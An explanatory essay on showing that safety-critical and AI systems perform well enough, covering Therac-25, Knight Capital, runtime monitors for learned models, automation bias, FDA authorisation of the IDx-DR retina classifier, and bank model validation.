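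An automated insulin pump cannot safely stop for long. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and a control algorithm adjusts the dose. Too much insulin can make a person with type 1 diabetes lose consciousness, while several hours without any can cause a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood, so the usual fallback is a fixed background dose. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which the FDA approved in 2016, delivers a fixed "safe basal" rate for up to 90 minutes when it lacks reliable sensor readings, then returns to the rates set for manual use. The FDA also requires pumps that take commands from a separate controller to continue safe therapy when communication is lost.

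A fixed dose does not respond to a meal or a run, so the user still has to watch for alarms. The fallback starts only if the pump detects the problem. A missing reading is easy to detect, but if the sensor reports high glucose when the true level is normal, the algorithm may give extra insulin without detecting a fault.

### Therac-25: removing the independent interlocks

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), which had installed only 11 of them. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. The Therac-25 could treat tissue near the surface with an electron beam, or direct a much stronger beam at a metal target to produce X-rays for deeper tumours. The stronger beam was dangerous if it reached the patient without the target and other equipment in place.

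The earlier Therac-20 had independent protective circuits that monitored the beam and mechanical interlocks that prevented unsafe settings. AECL gave more of this work to software in the Therac-25 and decided not to duplicate all the hardware protection (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*). One programmer had written the software over several years, reusing code from older machines.

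At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, a Therac-25 operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly changed the entry to electrons. Parts of the program ran at the same time and shared data without proper coordination, so the machine could miss a correction made while it was setting itself up. It missed this one and delivered a beam that did not match the equipment in place. The Therac-20's software contained the same error, but its hardware interlocks kept the error from hurting anyone.

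In March 1983, AECL carried out a safety analysis using a fault tree that apparently left out software errors. The analysts assumed that testing had reduced programming errors and excluded any that remained. They gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹, without justifying either figure. Leveson and Turner reported that AECL's quality assurance manager told users the software had 2,700 hours of testing, then clarified that he meant hours of use. Even if the software had not failed in those hours, the 3/n bound would have supported only a failure rate below one per 900 hours.

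The company also tried to remove individual causes. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, it blamed a small position switch, changed it and told users the machine was safer. In November, Canadian regulators asked for more hardware interlocks. Four of the six overdoses happened after that request. AECL eventually added a circuit that detects unsafe radiation and shuts off the beam after one pulse. Leveson and Turner described this as independent protection against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors, because the circuit works even if nobody knows why the beam is too strong.

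Leveson and Turner blamed the missing interlocks, but they also criticised the software engineering, the reuse of old code and AECL's slow response to its users, and they warned against attributing an accident to a single cause. Still, the Therac-20 and Therac-25 come close to a natural experiment, because the same software error had very different results with and without independent protection. Such protection may since have become less common. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective 30 years after the accidents, Leveson observed that software often controls the hardware backups that engineers still use.

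### Markets: limits, kill switches and halts

Trading firms use automatic controls at several points. Some reject a dangerous order before it reaches the exchange, while others cancel orders already there or pause the whole market.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in 2010. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls that reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, appear to be duplicates, or have a clearly wrong price or size. The broker must generally run these controls itself. It must also review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

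A broker has to set each limit low enough to take effect but high enough not to reject genuine orders. Even with a limit in place, a broker may have little protection. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists firms that chose unreasonable thresholds, could not justify them, or had no adequate procedure for restoring the old limit after a temporary increase.

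A kill switch acts after orders have been sent, by cancelling those that have not yet been executed. An EU rule, which the UK has kept, requires an investment firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every trading venue it uses. Under *Resilience of Trading Systems*, the firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader behind each order, so that it can cancel one program's orders without withdrawing the others. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's securities regulator, describes an effective kill switch as essential for risk management and orderly trading. But a kill switch cannot undo completed trades. A firm that has bought $1 billion of shares by mistake still owns them after using the switch, and it loses money if their price falls.

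Exchanges use circuit breakers when prices fall sharply. In the US, trading pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. A separate mechanism pauses trading in a single share for five minutes if its price reaches the edge of a permitted band and stays there for 15 seconds. According to TD Ameritrade, the market-wide breakers halted trading on four days in March 2020.

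A halt gives people time to check information and find buyers, but someone who must sell today may rush to sell before trading stops, which pushes prices closer to the threshold that triggers the halt. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modelled this "magnet effect" in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* and found that volatility rises sharply as prices near the threshold, a result supported by their analysis of market data. They also found that a circuit breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall, doing more harm when people trade mainly to share risk and more good when they mainly speculate irrationally.

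China introduced market-wide circuit breakers in January 2016 and suspended them within days, after they halted trading on 4 and 7 January. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility. The thresholds, 5% and 7%, were so close that the market quickly reached the second after reopening from the first halt. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against this design than against halts in general.

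### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in its order router, SMARS, cost it more than $460 million. The account below follows the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

SMARS took a customer's "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until they had filled it. An older function called Power Peg did the same. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted completed trades and stopped Power Peg at the right point, but did not retest Power Peg afterwards.

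In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require anyone to check the installation. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

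Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it received no signal that the parent orders were complete. SMARS turned 212 parent orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and about $3.15 billion of short positions, which were shares it had sold without owning.

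During the incident, staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. This made things worse, because the flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too. Reverting to an earlier version is a common fallback, but here the earlier version contained the fault.

The SEC wrote that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the incident, but this would have removed only one particular cause. Knight also had no check immediately before orders left SMARS to compare them with the orders that had come in and stop the router if they did not match. Such a check could have contained errors from other causes too. Knight did limit how far an order's price could be from the market price, but the limit did not apply to these orders, and duplicates at normal prices would have passed it anyway.

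Knight also had no firm-wide capital limit that could block orders automatically. The unwanted shares accumulated in an internal account with a $2 million limit, but nothing linked that limit to order entry. At the average pace of those 45 minutes, the account would have passed $2 million in about a second. Knight relied on staff to watch a monitoring screen that did not display the limits, gave no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy.

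Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the market access rule (SEC, 2013). The rule already required controls of this kind, and Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met it. But they had mostly checked that existing controls worked, and had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

### A monitor and a fallback for a learned model

Therac-25's radiation circuit and Knight's missing order check suggest a way to use a component that nobody fully trusts. In runtime assurance, the untrusted component does the normal work while a separate monitor checks a measurable condition. If the condition is not met, control passes to a simpler fallback that engineers can verify by conventional means.

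Suppose a learned model steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera pictures. The monitor does not need to decide whether the model has interpreted a picture correctly. It can use satellite positioning to check whether the aircraft is about to leave the pavement, and apply the brakes if so. It must act while the brakes can still help. At 10 metres per second, with a delay of one second and braking at 2 metres per second squared, the aircraft needs:

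10 × 1 + 10²/(2 × 2) = 35 metres

The monitor therefore has to trigger while the aircraft still has at least 35 metres to travel before the edge, plus a margin for positioning error. Cofer and colleagues demonstrated this kind of architecture in *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020), where monitors kept a taxiing aircraft safe despite defects in the neural network guiding it. In flight, braking would be useless, and the fallback would have to be a conventional controller that could keep the aircraft flying.

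The arithmetic is simple as long as the terms are right. Let λ be the rate at which the model fails dangerously, m the share of those failures that the monitor misses, q the chance that the fallback fails when needed, and a the rate of false alarms:

rate of harm ≈ λ × [m + (1 − m) × q] + a × q

If the model fails once in 1,000 hours, the monitor misses 1% of those failures and the fallback always works, the rate of undetected failures is 10⁻³ × 0.01, or 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the monitor misses half of the model's failures, the rate is 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, half the rate with no monitor. This can happen even if the monitor catches 99% of faults in a general test. For example, a second camera model trained on similar pictures would be a poor monitor because low sun might blind both.

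False alarms also carry risk. If the monitor raises one every 100 hours and the fallback fails once in 1,000 uses, false alarms add 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, which doubles the rate in the better case. Designers therefore cannot reduce the risk simply by making the monitor more sensitive.

Demonstrating the 1% figure by the 3/n rule would require the monitor to catch about 300 of the model's own dangerous failures without missing one. At one failure per 1,000 hours, collecting them in service would take about 300,000 hours. Engineers can search for failures in simulation instead, but these may differ from the failures that happen in use. Runtime assurance is most convincing when the monitor checks a quantity such as position, dose or money spent, because its accuracy then depends little on why the model failed.

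### Why a confident wrong answer gives no signal

The clinic's retina classifier has no measurable boundary like the taxiway edge. If it calls a diseased eye healthy, nothing measurable happens until the patient's sight gets worse, perhaps years later. The obvious alternative is to send a picture to a doctor when the classifier's confidence is low.

A two-way classifier typically adds up evidence into a number z and converts it into a confidence:

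confidence in "diseased" = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The formula gives 50% at z = 0 and 0.7% at z = −5, or 99.3% confidence in "healthy". Training makes these numbers useful for pictures like those in the training set, but the formula doesn't measure whether a new picture resembles them. A picture from a faulty camera could also produce z = −5, and the clinic would receive the same confident answer as for a healthy eye. Unlike a crashed program or a missing file, this answer triggers no error message, because it is a normal output.

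Researchers have built detectors to recognise unfamiliar inputs. They are often measured by the chance that they rate a randomly chosen unfamiliar picture as more unfamiliar than a familiar one, where guessing would achieve 50%. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared many methods on a standard classifier of everyday photographs. Using the classifier's own confidence as the detector scored about 85% when the unfamiliar pictures looked very different from the training pictures, and about 76% when they looked similar. A newer method, ASH, scored about 96% on the very different pictures but only 78% on the similar ones.

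A detector that scores 76% can be a poor monitor. If the scores for familiar and unfamiliar pictures follow bell curves of equal width, a detector set to reject 5% of familiar pictures would catch only about 26% of unfamiliar ones. It would miss the other 74%, so m in the formula above would be 0.74 for failures caused by unfamiliar pictures. With a runway camera that makes one decision a second, the detector would also raise 180 false alarms an hour.

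In *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 methods for detecting unfamiliar images on 14 medical datasets, and found that results from everyday photographs did not carry over to medical images. A clinic would therefore have to test a detector on its own kind of images, including the unfamiliar cases it expects. The clinic would still not know how the detector performs on cases that nobody expected.

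Detecting unfamiliar pictures is also different from detecting errors, because the classifier may be right about a picture from a new camera and wrong about an ordinary one. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* (Jaeger et al., 2023) compared methods for detecting a classifier's failures and found that the plain confidence score performed best overall. A detector for unfamiliar pictures may still be worth having, since it can catch gross problems such as the wrong body part or a half-empty file, but it does not justify assuming a small m for every kind of failure.

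### The human as fallback

Many designs rely on a person as the fallback, as Boeing's assessment of the 737 MAX did. That person helps only by noticing when the machine is wrong, and the machine's answer may influence what they see. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite evidence against it.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who graded 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25%, and the most experienced 46%. A designer who used the 80% figure to estimate how many of the machine's errors reviewers would catch would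 overestimate the least experienced group by a factor of four.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) also measured unaided performance. Working from written cases of patients with acute breathing failure, 457 US hospital clinicians got 73% of the diagnoses right without AI. A standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. The researchers randomly assigned some clinicians to see pictures highlighting what had influenced the model, which sometimes made the bias visible. These explanations did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased model. Both experiments included many more AI errors than a good product would make, and the clinicians were not treating real patients.

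Rarer errors may be harder to catch. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1 in 100 did. This suggests that people may become a weaker check as the model improves, although the volunteers were not clinicians.

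Clinicians may also lose skill if they rarely work without AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In the three months before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. Even with AI, doctors in the later period found growths in only 25.3% of patients, less than the earlier rate without it, which suggests that something besides skill may also have changed.

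Other studies show that human review does add protection, particularly when the reviewer forms an opinion independently. In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower and colleagues, 2023), two radiologists and an AI system each examined X-rays of the same 55,581 women. Radiologists then discussed the flagged cases and decided whom to recall. The AI system's flags alone would have led to the discovery of 246 cancers. Adding one radiologist raised this to 261, and adding both raised it to 269. Two radiologists without AI would have found 250.

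It also matters which cases people review. Leibig and colleagues, in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (2022), simulated a system that decided the cases where it was confident and sent the rest to a radiologist. On its own, the AI was less accurate than an average radiologist. Compared with the radiologist alone, the combination raised the share of cancers detected by 2.6 percentage points and the share of healthy women correctly cleared by 1.0 point, while automating 63% of the readings. But the simulation used past cases, and no radiologist would have reviewed the cancer cases that the AI confidently classified as healthy.

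## How does a medical device show that it performs well enough?

A manufacturer measures how often its device gives the right answer for the kind of patients it will serve, then argues that the benefit of correct answers outweighs the harm of mistakes. For a new type of device, the FDA judges this evidence on its own merits. Most AI devices reach the US market by another route. The manufacturer shows that its device is about as safe and effective as one already on sale, and may not have to recruit any patients to do so.

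### Weighing benefit against risk

Under US regulations, a device is considered safe when its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks. Manufacturers organise this judgement using ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, which defines risk as a combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. The manufacturer lists the hazards, estimates the risk from each, and compares it with its own limits. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer first tries to change the design, then adds protection such as an alarm, and only then relies on warnings or training. The manufacturer must show that the medical benefit outweighs any risk that is still above the limit.

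Suppose 10% of the clinic's patients have diabetic eye disease, the classifier misses 13% of them, and one in 50 of those it misses loses sight before anyone finds the disease:

0.10 × 0.13 × 0.02 = 0.00026, or 26 patients per 100,000

Whether the classifier's error rate is acceptable in a given place depends on the care patients there would get without it. Without the classifier, perhaps half of the diseased patients would go unexamined. At the same risk of one in 50, 100 patients per 100,000 would lose their sight, so the classifier is well worth using if the patients it refers get treatment. But in a town where specialists already examine 95% of patients and miss nothing, only 10 per 100,000 would lose their sight, and replacing the specialists with the classifier would do harm.

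A trial can measure the 13%, but the one in 50 is harder to estimate, because it depends on how fast the disease advances and when the patient next sees a doctor.

### The three US routes

FDA puts devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines the route.

| Route | Devices | What the manufacturer must show | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | Class III, the highest risk, including many life-sustaining implants | Reasonable assurance that this device is safe and effective | Absolute |
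| De Novo classification | A new type of low or moderate risk, with no equivalent on sale | Probable benefits outweigh probable risks, given the controls FDA sets for the type | Absolute |
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly class II, with an equivalent already on sale | Substantial equivalence to that earlier device, the "predicate" | Relative |

An absolute floor here means FDA judges the device on its own performance. The law does not give a number, so FDA and the manufacturer must agree on one for each trial.

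When FDA puts a device in class II through a De Novo decision, it also writes "special controls", which are requirements for every later device of that type. The new device can then serve as a predicate, so later manufacturers can use the 510(k) route, where they have to meet the special controls and show equivalence. The relative test can therefore include some absolute requirements.

For 510(k) clearance, the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the evidence must show that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) confirms that an AI device can be equivalent to a device without AI on these terms. According to *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation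 Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), nearly all AI devices on the US market got there through the 510(k) route, which does not require prospective testing on people. In a prospective study, researchers recruit patients and then test them, whereas in a retrospective study they run the device on existing records.

### How many patients a floor requires

A diagnostic test normally has to meet a minimum sensitivity, which is the share of diseased people it identifies, and a minimum specificity, which is the share of healthy people it clears. Only diseased patients count towards sensitivity, so the number of them needed usually determines the size of the trial.

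Let p₀ be the floor and p₁ the device's true sensitivity. The approximate number of diseased patients needed is:

n = [(z_α√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Setting z_α to 1.96 gives a device exactly at the floor only a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. Setting z_β to 0.84 gives a device with sensitivity p₁ an 80% chance of passing. For a floor of 85% and a true sensitivity of 90%:

n = [(1.96 × 0.357 + 0.84 × 0.300) / 0.05]² ≈ 360

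The device would have to detect about 89% of these patients to pass. If 10% of the people who attend the clinic have the disease, the manufacturer must enrol about 3,600 people to find 360 who do.

The number of diseased patients a trial needs depends heavily on how far the device's true sensitivity is above the floor. A device with a true sensitivity of 95% would need fewer than 80, and one with 87% would need about 2,400, which would mean enrolling about 24,000 people. A manufacturer can make the trial smaller by negotiating a lower floor or by recruiting people who are more likely to be ill, and the manufacturer did both in the best-known trial of an AI diagnostic device.

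### The IDx-DR trial

IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye's blood vessels that can cause blindness. It reports whether the patient has "more than mild" disease, which calls for a referral to a specialist. In April 2018, it became the first AI system the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the images.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the study behind that decision. The study enrolled 900 adults with diabetes, none previously diagnosed with retinopathy, at 10 US primary care sites. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures for IDx-DR after four hours of training. A certified photographer then used a different camera to take wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes, along with a scan that measures the thickness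 of the retina. Three expert readers graded these photographs by majority vote, without seeing IDx-DR's output. An outside contractor locked the system and held the results, so the company had no access to the system during the trial.

Partway through, the researchers began specifically recruiting patients with high blood sugar so that the study would include enough people with the disease. By the published counts, 32% of the patients recruited this way had it, compared with about 19% of the others.

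| Measure | Target | Value the trial had to rule out | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 75% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 77.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

IDx-DR detected 173 of 198 patients with the disease and cleared 556 of 621 without it. (The percentages in the table come from a statistical model, which corrects the specificity for the extra high-risk patients.)

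The trial had two thresholds for each measure. For sensitivity, the researchers planned to rule out a value of 75%, assuming that the true value was 85%. They therefore needed only 149 diseased patients, which matches the formula above with a power of 85%. The estimate of 87.2% is above the 85% target, but its interval extends below it. A system with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% would do at least this well in about one trial in five. If IDx-DR's true sensitivity is 87.2%, the researchers would need about 2,000 diseased patients, ten times as many as the trial had, to show with the usual confidence that it exceeds 85%. The specificity result is much firmer, since its whole interval lies above the target.

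These figures do not apply to people who already had blurred vision, floaters or persistent vision loss, or who had received laser treatment or injections, because the researchers excluded them. Another 73 people completed the procedures but are not in the main analysis, including 40 for whom the experts had no complete grading. If IDx-DR had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, which is below the target but still high enough to rule out a true sensitivity of 75%.

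IDx-DR itself rejected the pictures of the other 33 as too poor, and 10 of these people had the disease. Counting those 10 as missed would lower the sensitivity to 83%. But under the instructions, the clinic should retest or refer anyone without a result, so "insufficient quality" works as a safe state if the clinic follows them.

### What FDA decided

FDA put the system in class II in its decision summary, *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR*. The full text, which the medical software consultancy Innolitics reproduces in *IDx-DR*, includes the benefit-risk judgement. FDA counted easier access to screening and earlier treatment as benefits. It considered a false alarm a small risk, because the only consequence is an eye examination that people with diabetes should have every year anyway. The main risk was a missed case, which FDA thought later screening would probably catch, since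 the disease usually progresses slowly.

This last argument is weaker than it looks, because IDx-DR's errors are not independent from one test to the next. If they were, a system that misses 13% of cases in one test would miss fewer than 2% in two. In a separate study, staff put 24 people through the whole procedure 10 times each, and IDx-DR gave the same answer every time for 23 of them. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on who holds the camera, but a second test of an unchanged eye will probably repeat the first mistake. FDA's argument therefore depends on the disease becoming easier to detect as it gets worse. The trial supports this, because IDx-DR detected everyone whose retinopathy had reached a more advanced grade, including all 16 people with the most severe form.

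FDA also wrote special controls for "retinal diagnostic software", which are now in eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*. A manufacturer of such software must:

- document the software on the basis of a hazard analysis, including how it manages component failures and cybersecurity vulnerabilities
- test sensitivity, specificity and predictive values under the expected conditions of use, with confidence intervals
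- measure how much results vary between users and cameras
- provide training, and test its effect on users
- set out what level of technical change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness
- describe the clinical results and the device's limits in the labelling.

The controls require the manufacturer to report the device's sensitivity but do not set a minimum. AEYE-DS, a later device of the same type, had acceptance levels of 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity, according to Innolitics. It could therefore meet its criteria with a sensitivity below IDx-DR's target.

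### What a floor leaves out

Setting a performance floor involves judging which mistakes matter more. Lowering the score at which a classifier reports disease catches more cases but sends more healthy people to a specialist. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of them diseased, a device exactly at IDx-DR's two targets would miss 15 cases and refer about 158 healthy people, while one exactly at AEYE-DS's levels would miss 18 and refer 117. Whether catching three more cases justifies 41 more unnecessary referrals depends on how much spare time the local specialists have, so it can't be determined from a trial.

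Doctors and patients also need to know how likely a result is to be correct, which depends on how common the disease is. In the IDx-DR trial, 73% of the people with a positive result had the disease. At a clinic where 10% of patients have it, this would fall to about 51%, assuming the same sensitivity and specificity.

A device's measured accuracy is its agreement with a reference standard, which can itself be wrong. In the IDx-DR trial, retinal scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 people. Expert readers identified only six of them from the photographs, while IDx-DR flagged 16. An imperfect reference can therefore count a correct answer as a false alarm, or make a device look better than it is if both make the same mistakes. An almost identical version of IDx-DR reached a sensitivity of 97% in a laboratory study whose experts graded the same pictures that the system analysed.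 Abràmoff and colleagues gave this as one likely reason why sensitivity dropped to 87% in the trial, along with poorer pictures from newly trained staff and a more realistic mix of patients.

An average may also hide a group for which the device works badly. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of age, sex, race or ethnicity on sensitivity, but 198 diseased patients are too few to rule one out. If 28% of them were Black, as in the whole analysed group, there were about 56 Black patients with the disease. If true sensitivity were 80% for them and 90% for everyone else, a trial of this size would miss the difference more than half the time. The 73 people left out of the analysis were also more often Black (47%, compared with 28% of those analysed) and much more often had cataracts or other lens problems. The paper reports no significant difference by race, although a simple comparison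 of those two percentages would give one.

A correct diagnosis helps a patient only if someone acts on it. Abràmoff and colleagues report that fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should, and that earlier studies found sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% for ophthalmologists examining eyes directly. With the highest of these sensitivities and 50% attendance, specialists would find about 37 of every 100 patients with the disease. If IDx-DR tested all 100 at their ordinary clinic, it would flag 87. If half of those 87 then went to a specialist, about 44 would be seen, and the specialist might miss some of them. If 80% went, about 70 would be seen. The benefit to patients depends about as much on attendance as on the classifier, and the trial did not measure attendance or later eyesight.

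A relative floor can also let performance decline from one device to the next. Suppose that each new device may be up to three percentage points less sensitive than its predicate and still count as equivalent. If the first detects 87% of cases, the fourth could detect only 78%, even though every comparison was acceptable. FDA does not apply a fixed three-point rule, and special controls can limit the drift by requiring fresh clinical data, but a manufacturer may be able to supply those data from old records. For version 2.3 of IDx-DR, which used the 510(k) route, the company ran the modified algorithm on an existing dataset, according to Innolitics. This is a reasonable way to check a modest change to a system that has already had a prospective trial, but it is much less convincing if the original device never had one.

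### The evidence behind authorised AI devices

IDx-DR had stronger evidence than most AI medical devices. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) covered every AI device on the FDA's public list up to August 2024. About half had a reported clinical performance study, and about a quarter were publicly documented as having none. Around 2% of the studies chose at random which patients or doctors used the device. Fewer than a third of the studies reported results by sex, and about a quarter by age group.

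These figures come from public summaries, and a manufacturer may have given FDA more information than its summary shows. But doctors deciding whether to use a device have only the summary.

Published research does not fill the gap on subgroups, at least in radiology, where most AI devices are. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (2026) reviewed 545 studies of products on sale. In 392 of them, the researchers recorded how many patients were in groups defined by age, sex, or race and ethnicity. Only 77 of the 545 studies (14%) reported both these numbers and the product's performance in the groups. In most of the others, the researchers apparently had the data to compare groups but did not publish a comparison.

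Evidence that devices improve patients' health is rarer still. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) found trials that measured patient outcomes for only 3 of the 1,357 devices. It searched the medical literature automatically and followed the links to registered trials in FDA's summaries, so it could have missed a trial that used a different product name. But it would have had to miss 65 tested devices for the true share to reach 5%. Not every device needs an outcome trial. For software that measures the volume of an organ on a scan, showing that the measurement is accurate may be enough, because doctors already know how to use that volume.

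Recalls give some idea of what goes wrong after a device is cleared. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps* (2025) matched 950 AI devices to FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices had been recalled, in a total of 182 recall events, and about 43% of these events came within a year of clearance. More testing before sale might have found the faults that appeared so soon.

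Recalls are a poor measure of how well the models work. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that AI devices include implants and large imaging machines as well as software, so a recall may have nothing to do with the learned model. Somebody also has to notice a fault before a company can recall the product. Users will report a scanner that won't start the same day, but a classifier that misses a few extra cases in one group of patients may stay in use for years.

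### FDA's draft guidance on AI devices

In January 2025, FDA published draft guidance that would close several of these gaps if manufacturers followed it. FDA asks manufacturers to describe how they established the reference standard, how uncertain it is, and how much the clinicians behind it disagreed. Manufacturers should keep test data away from the developers and generally collect them from different clinical sites than the development data. FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. One reason for using different sites is that a model may rely on an incidental mark, such as a ruler beside a suspected skin cancer, and test pictures with the same rulers would not reveal this.

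Manufacturers should also set the criteria for success before the study and justify the number of patients. They should report results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, clinical site and equipment. The study should include "reasonable numbers" of patients from each subgroup, but it needs enough to prove something about a subgroup only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about it. A difference like the ten-point gap above could therefore still go unnoticed.

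If a doctor makes the final decision, FDA may want a comparison of doctors working with and without the device. This comparison can detect the automation bias described in the previous section, which a test of the classifier alone cannot. The draft also refers manufacturers to ISO 14971 and to AAMI CR34971, a companion document on machine learning. It adds that users may misunderstand what an output means, a hazard that is easy to overlook.

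The guidance does not appear to be final. In July 2026, FDA still labelled it "Draft" and "Not for implementation". *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* includes the final version on its lower-priority B-list, and that fiscal year ended on 30 September. A final version would still consist of recommendations, and manufacturers could satisfy the law in other ways. FDA's separate guidance on planned changes to AI devices is already final, and the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, dates from August 2025.

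### How much evidence should come before sale?

One argument for requiring less evidence is that delay harms patients. If a device would find disease in people whom nobody now examines, some of them will lose their sight during each year spent on a larger trial. A trial of 3,600 people is also expensive, and a small company may drop a useful product because it cannot pay for one. Old records can supply far more patients than a prospective trial, including more from small subgroups. And no trial at ten clinics can show how a device will perform at a thousand, so some of the evidence has to come from ordinary use. If problems appear then, a manufacturer can correct software faster than it can replace an implant.

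However, ordinary use produces this evidence only if somebody collects it. At the accuracy measured in its trial, IDx-DR would give about 830 negative results for every 1,000 patients at a clinic where 10% have the disease, and about 13 of those results would be wrong. To find 30 missed cases, specialists would have to re-examine about 2,000 people whom the system had cleared. Clinics that bought the system because they were short of specialists are unlikely to do that. A manufacturer already selling a product also has less reason to pay for a study that might show the product to be worse than expected.

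The 2026 study *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls* argues for controlled market introduction until the evidence is robust, which would avoid delaying every device until a full trial is complete. For the retina classifier, this could mean starting at a limited number of clinics, with specialists re-examining a random sample of the patients it clears. Patients at those clinics would get earlier access, and the manufacturer would have to pay for the examinations that reveal missed cases.

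The argument for lighter evidence is strongest when a mistake soon becomes obvious or a doctor checks the output independently. It is weakest for a device like IDx-DR, which works without a doctor and whose most serious mistake, a missed case of disease, looks the same as a correct negative result.

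## How does a bank show that a model is good enough?

A bank compares a model's forecasts with what then happened, and gives people who did not build the model the authority to challenge it. It also holds capital, funding from shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The bank can check a model of trading losses against new results every working day, and a poor record automatically raises the capital it needs. Checking a model used to decide who gets a loan takes years, and the bank never finds out whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

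### Model risk and the parts of validation

The main US text is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). Three bank supervisors issued it in April 2026: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). It replaced *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7), which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in 2011.

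The agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models. A model can cause losses because it is wrong, or because somebody uses a sound one for the wrong purpose. For example, a model that accurately forecasts defaults on car loans to salaried workers may be badly wrong about loans to small businesses. The bank should match its effort to the model's importance and purpose, so a model behind a $20 billion mortgage portfolio needs a far more rigorous review than one used to choose which customers get a leaflet.

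Validation begins with conceptual soundness. Reviewers ask why the developers chose the model's data, inputs and methods, and whether the tests during development could have exposed a weakness. Outcomes analysis then compares the model's outputs with real events. In backtesting, which is one form of this analysis, the bank checks past forecasts against results from a period that the developers did not use to build the model. Ongoing monitoring lasts as long as the model is in use, because customers, products and markets change.

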